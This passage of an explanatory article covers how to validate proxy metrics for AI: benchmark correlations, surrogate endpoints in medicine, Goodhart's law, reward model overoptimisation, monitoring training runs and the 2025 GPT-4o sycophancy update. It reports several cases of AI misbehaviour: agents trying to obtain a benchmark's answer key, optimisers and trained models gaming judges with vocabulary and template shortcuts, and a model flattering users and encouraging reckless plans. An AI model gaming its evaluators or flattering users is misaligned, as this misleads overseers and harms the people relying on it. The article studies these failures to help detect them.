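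Benchmarks of bias, refusal and unsafe content detection often did not agree with other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning agreed well, but a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark agreed about as well as two benchmarks of the same concept. The clearest case was accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Its ranking of models correlated more strongly with the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

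In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model could pick John because of a stereotype or careless reasoning, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally.

Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they grade answers in similar ways. Desai and colleagues found that they could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models far better from whether both used a model judge than from whether both claimed to measure the same concept. When they divided the grading formats more finely, a shared concept did matter, but only about half as much as a shared format. Agreement between two safety benchmarks is therefore more persuasive if one uses a model judge and the other uses multiple choice.

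The study did not control for general ability, which may explain some of the overlap between knowledge and reasoning. Bias benchmarks could agree weakly even if all of them are well made, because "bias" may cover several things that don't correlate with each other.

Studies that correlate scores across models need many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents. At first, among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks (correlation −0.64), which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

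Another check, which takes almost no effort, is to score a policy that can't have the quality the proxy is meant to measure. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a policy that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this policy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

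One safety score that did not fail was AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. After adjusting for the models' scores on two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. With 19 models the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests concern compliance with harmful requests. The result is decent evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but not that it measures other kinds of safety.

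### Patients with the same score and different needs

A proxy that works overall can fail for one group. The best-documented case is the earlier example of using health costs as a proxy for health needs, where a comparison within subgroups revealed the failure.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. The hospital's software gave each patient a risk score and automatically selected those above the 97th percentile for extra care. The team compared Black and white patients whose scores were the same:

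| Comparison at similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was accurate for both Black and white patients when checked against costs, which the software was predicting, but badly off when checked against health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which the patients at the threshold were equally ill, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

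A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, and it may miss conditions in people who see doctors less often. The team therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure, so the choice of health measure is unlikely to explain the result.

To test how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the quantity each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The models' predictions were highly correlated, so an overall correlation would have given little sign of this difference.

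### A drug that improved the marker and killed patients

All the comparisons so far observe a proxy and a target quantity without changing either, so they can't establish what happens to the target when someone deliberately raises the proxy. Medical researchers learned this through serious harm to patients.

Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as death, because waiting for deaths takes years. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them for that reason. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment randomly received either one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide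 or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

In 1989, as the first results of that trial came out, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. Textbooks usually give them as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the marker.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The marker predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same marker value, the outcome no longer depends on who had the treatment.

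The fourth condition is the hard one, since it requires the marker to capture the treatment's entire effect. Some invented numbers show what can happen without it:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with many extra beats | 50% | 10% |
| Deaths among those patients | 10% | 14% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 4% | 8% |
| Deaths overall | 7% | 8.6% |

The drug greatly improves the marker, and the marker predicts death in both columns. Yet more patients die with the drug, because it also causes harm by some other route, which adds four percentage points to the death rate in each group. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. If the fourth condition had held, the drug would have cut the death rate to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%.

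Proxy metrics in AI are fairly similar to markers in medicine. Comparing the benchmark scores of existing models is like observing untreated patients, and changing how a model is trained is like giving a drug. A marker that works for one drug can fail for another with different side effects. Similarly, a benchmark that tracks quality across models of different sizes may stop doing so when a developer trains on questions similar to the benchmark's. Evidence for a proxy therefore applies to the kind of change it was tested on, and the proxy needs to be checked again when the training method changes.

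Prentice's fourth condition also suggests how to make that check. The company can take answers that passed its exam, some from before a change in training and some from after, and compare how well the patients did. If patients did worse with the newer answers, the exam does not measure something that the change affected.

METR's data allow a rough version of this comparison. Among code changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted 68% of those written by people and about 40% of those written by models, so the tests clearly left out something maintainers cared about. Some of the difference is because the human-written changes had already been through earlier rounds of review.

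### Raising the proxy and watching the target

A randomised trial is the most direct way to do the fifth check. The company could give half its users the current assistant and half a version that scores five points higher. Suppose 10% of users now get unsafe care and the new version would reduce this to 8%. The company would need about 3,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular product could run a trial of this size, but it would take far more resources than most teams put into validating a benchmark.

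Smaller interventions can at least test what a benchmark responds to. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests giving a model different personality traits and checking whether its safety score changes while its score on a knowledge test such as MMLU stays the same. If so, the safety benchmark probably measures something besides competence. This helps address the worry about safetywashing because it holds the model fixed. It doesn't establish that the other thing being measured is safety, since a timid personality might raise the score by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

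Where nobody can run a trial, researchers can study people who adopted a tool at different times. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this for AI coding tools, with data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and then followed both. These are the estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

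| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

A manager who used commits as a proxy for finished software would have reported a 180% gain, although releases rose by only 30%. Commits may have been a reasonable proxy when people typed all the code. AI coding tools made writing code much easier, but people still had to review it, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains between commits and releases to these bottlenecks.

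Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so as a busy project begins, which would exaggerate every effect in the table. The team found no sign that adopters' output was rising relative to other developers' before adoption, and as a check it ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. This bias could produce the pattern only if it inflated commits far more than releases.

Releases are still only a proxy for software that people want, so the team also looked at what happened to apps after release in four marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a growing share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover good ones. The data can't yet separate these explanations. They also exclude companies' internal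 software and measure quality only through ratings and downloads.

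## Checking a proxy while a model is optimised against it

A proxy that tracks the target quantity well before training can stop tracking it during training, because training changes the answers the proxy scores. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

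In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the target plus noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | The answer that a reward model likes best out of 100 is good, but not as good as its score |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and target holds for ordinary answers and breaks for extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a page, and training pushes the model to write ten |
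| Causal | Proxy and target go together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the target | Well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
| Adversarial | The system being scored games the proxy | An agent looks for a benchmark's answer key |

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal mechanism. They expected no adversarial failures in their experiments because their models were too weak. That assumption is no longer safe, because *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites a real incident in which agents tried to obtain a benchmark's answer key.

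### Picking the best of 100 answers

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds independent noise with the same variance. The proxy's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top proxy score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the quality to expect behind such a score:

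expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected quality is half the score, or about 1.8. If the best of the 100 answers were chosen by actual quality, it would average 2.5. Selecting by the proxy therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, and the score is twice the actual gain.

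With this kind of noise, choosing from more answers always helps a little. The result is very different if the proxy is usually exact but makes rare, enormous mistakes. Suppose it scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and gives the other one, which is only of average quality, the highest score of all. These are the expected qualities of the chosen answer:

| Answers to choose from | Truly best | Chosen by the noisy proxy | Chosen by the proxy with rare mistakes |
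|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second proxy is much better with 100 answers but worthless with 10,000, because by then the selection almost certainly includes one of its mistakes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution (how often very large errors occur) determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

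### True reward rises, then falls

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

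They tried two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from where they started by the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the true reward:

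best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces the reward. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

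The proxy score kept rising after the true reward started to fall. Normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed it mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which the optimised answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many helped substantially. Larger reward models also led to less overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at about the same distance from the initial model.

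A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes as a deduction from the reward for drifting away from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the true reward achievable at a given distance from the initial model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. The 2023 paper had more promising results from combining several reward models cautiously, which reduced overoptimisation even with 25% label noise.

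The experiment used GPT-3-era models and replaced human judgments with the gold model's, so it left out any gap between what people choose and what they want. The basic pattern has still held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too.

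Gao and colleagues found no neat law for how the amount of data affects the achievable gain, but the later *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that 300,000 comparisons allow only about a quarter more improvement than 3,000. It also suggests that the limit K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

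### Errors among the top scores

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, offers a model small enough to calculate exactly. A system can give only five answers, and two faulty proxies score them:

| Answer | Share at the start | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
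| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Optimisation multiplies each answer's share by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A larger λ means more pressure. Under proxy A, the results are:

| Pressure (λ) | Share of c | Share of d and e | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 55% | 31% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
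| 20 | 20% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation pressure mainly moves the system from the worthless answer a to the excellent answer c. Once a has almost disappeared, more pressure moves it from c to the overrated answers d and e. Best-of-n causes the same shifts faster. The true reward peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates and falls to 0.29 with 100, which is lower than with no selection.

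Proxy B overrates the most common answer, so the true reward falls from the start, reaching about 0.09 at λ = 20. A simple check before training would have caught this, because proxy B correctly ranks only 21% of pairs of different answers drawn from the initial system.

Proxy A would have looked excellent on the same check, because it ranks 94% of those pairs correctly. But at λ = 6, when the true reward is at its peak, proxy A is already worse than chance, ranking only 27% of pairs drawn from the system at that stage correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the general point that the result depends more on a proxy's accuracy among the best answers than on its average error.

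A system can also exploit a proxy without training. Wahi describes a production system in which an optimiser rewrote the prompt to use vocabulary that the model judge scored highly. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Some reward errors do no harm

Some scoring errors don't push a model in the wrong direction. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed training methods that, like GRPO, compare each answer's score with the model's current average. Suppose that average is 0.5 and a bad answer gets 0.2 when it deserves 0. Both scores are below the average, so training makes the answer less likely either way and the error is harmless.

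A scoring error can even help training if it gives a mediocre answer too low a score. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Because the mediocre answer was more common at the start, training concentrated on it and stalled. When the mediocre answer wrongly received −1, training moved straight to the best one.

Partial credit can cause the same problem in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model initially followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work. In some cases, however, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing failed.

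Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly matter. How rare the answers must be depends on the amount of training, because the maximum probability covered by the proof shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An error that is harmless in a short run could therefore ruin a long one. So the proof need not conflict with Wahi's example, where answers that were rare at first caused all the damage.

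If errors differ this much in their effects, counting them should be a poor way to predict training results. Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring mistakes among answers that scored below the language model's average usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

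*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found something similar in reward models that write out their judgments. Those that reasoned before judging did better than the others on fixed tests, but usually did worse once a language model was trained against them. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than finished ones. Both studies used a model to define true quality, so the exact correlations may not carry over to human preferences. Still, a team choosing between reward models would probably learn more from a short training run with each than from a leaderboard.

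### Monitoring a training run

Validating a proxy before use is still worthwhile, since it would catch a proxy like B. Catching one like A requires measurements during training. The company with the medical assistant could make them like this:

1. Choose a measure of quality that plays no part in training, such as doctors' verdicts or a stronger model judge that doctors have checked.
2. At regular intervals, have the current model answer a random sample of held-out questions, and grade the new answers with both the proxy and the trusted measure. Labels on last month's answers say little about today's.
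3. Plot the two scores on the same chart.
4. Decide before training what fall in the trusted score will stop the run, and save each checkpoint so that the company can go back to the best one.
5. Keep a final set of questions that nobody uses until the end. Every decision to stop or continue passes a little information from the monitoring questions into the choice of model.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two judges' scores while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, scored answers using a list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions using criteria written by doctors. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's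 score on the same answers climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The training judge scored far more generously than the stronger judge from the beginning, but that alone wasn't evidence of a problem, because a constant bias moves a whole curve up or down and can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for divergence and ignored the size of the gap. The stronger judge's errors could also have changed during training, so the team examined which criteria the training judge was wrongly marking as met, and found signs that the model had learned template-like shortcuts.

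Their remedy was to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raised the score. On the medical questions with the 8B model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The ordinary run had peaked at 31.2%, so going back to its best checkpoint would have gained at least as much. That peak is probably a little too high, because choosing the best of 30 noisy checkpoints favours lucky ones, just as choosing the best of 100 answers does. The company should therefore use fresh questions to measure the checkpoint it picks.

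A monitor that resembles the proxy is likely to fail along with it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad proxy for legal skill that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Their warning score for empty legal style depended almost entirely on length, so it soon stayed near its maximum and stopped being informative.

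Even the average correctness score showed what looks like a small decline, from 0.10 before training to about 0.03 afterwards, although the model had almost stopped giving answers. The score was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%. Afterwards, it was right 7% of the time and wrong 4%. Plotting the share of questions answered would have revealed the problem immediately. The experiment was a single run, and many responses hit a length limit before reaching the answer, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to avoid giving answers or ran out of space.

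### How well do stopping rules work?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a simple rule: stop when the held-out score falls twice in a row, and keep the best checkpoint. They compared it with two alternatives in a simulation where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs went bad partway through:

| Stopping rule | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
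| Two falls in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

Training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off in both good and bad runs. The held-out score worked much better, but it needed frequent, fairly precise measurements. With the noisiest scores in the test, the rule caught 70% of the bad runs and its false alarm rate rose to 14%. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

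The near-perfect figures depend heavily on healthy runs improving to the end, as they did in the simulation. Real runs often level off. If quality is flat and each check adds independent noise, two falls in a row will occur by chance in about half of runs with six checks and 77% of runs with ten. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the model had started exploiting the proxy.

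A more cautious rule requires the fall from the best checkpoint to exceed its margin of error. With 200 newly graded answers per check and a pass rate near 30%, that margin is about 9 points. A fall like the one in the science run would clearly exceed it, but the decline of about 3 points in the medical run would not. Using the same questions at each check narrows the margin, and so does pooling several checks.

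If monitoring reveals a problem, the company can retrain the proxy with its new labels and continue. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh proxy, would add βd ln k to the true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

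The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, like other preference labels, can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

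Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable evaluation and A/B results, and it decided to release the model based on those results.

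Wahi's distinction between new inputs and a new evaluator helps explain why the A/B test was of so little use here. The test used new conversations, so it could have exposed a model that only did well on familiar prompts. But it still scored answers largely by users' immediate reactions, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A user who enjoys being told that a reckless plan is brilliant will give a thumbs-up in both training and the A/B test.

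OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. Those comments could reveal problems that ratings miss, though people who volunteer to test a chatbot may differ from those who rely on it for personal advice. To find out whether the advice was good, the company would have to follow up with users later, as the nurses do in the medical example.
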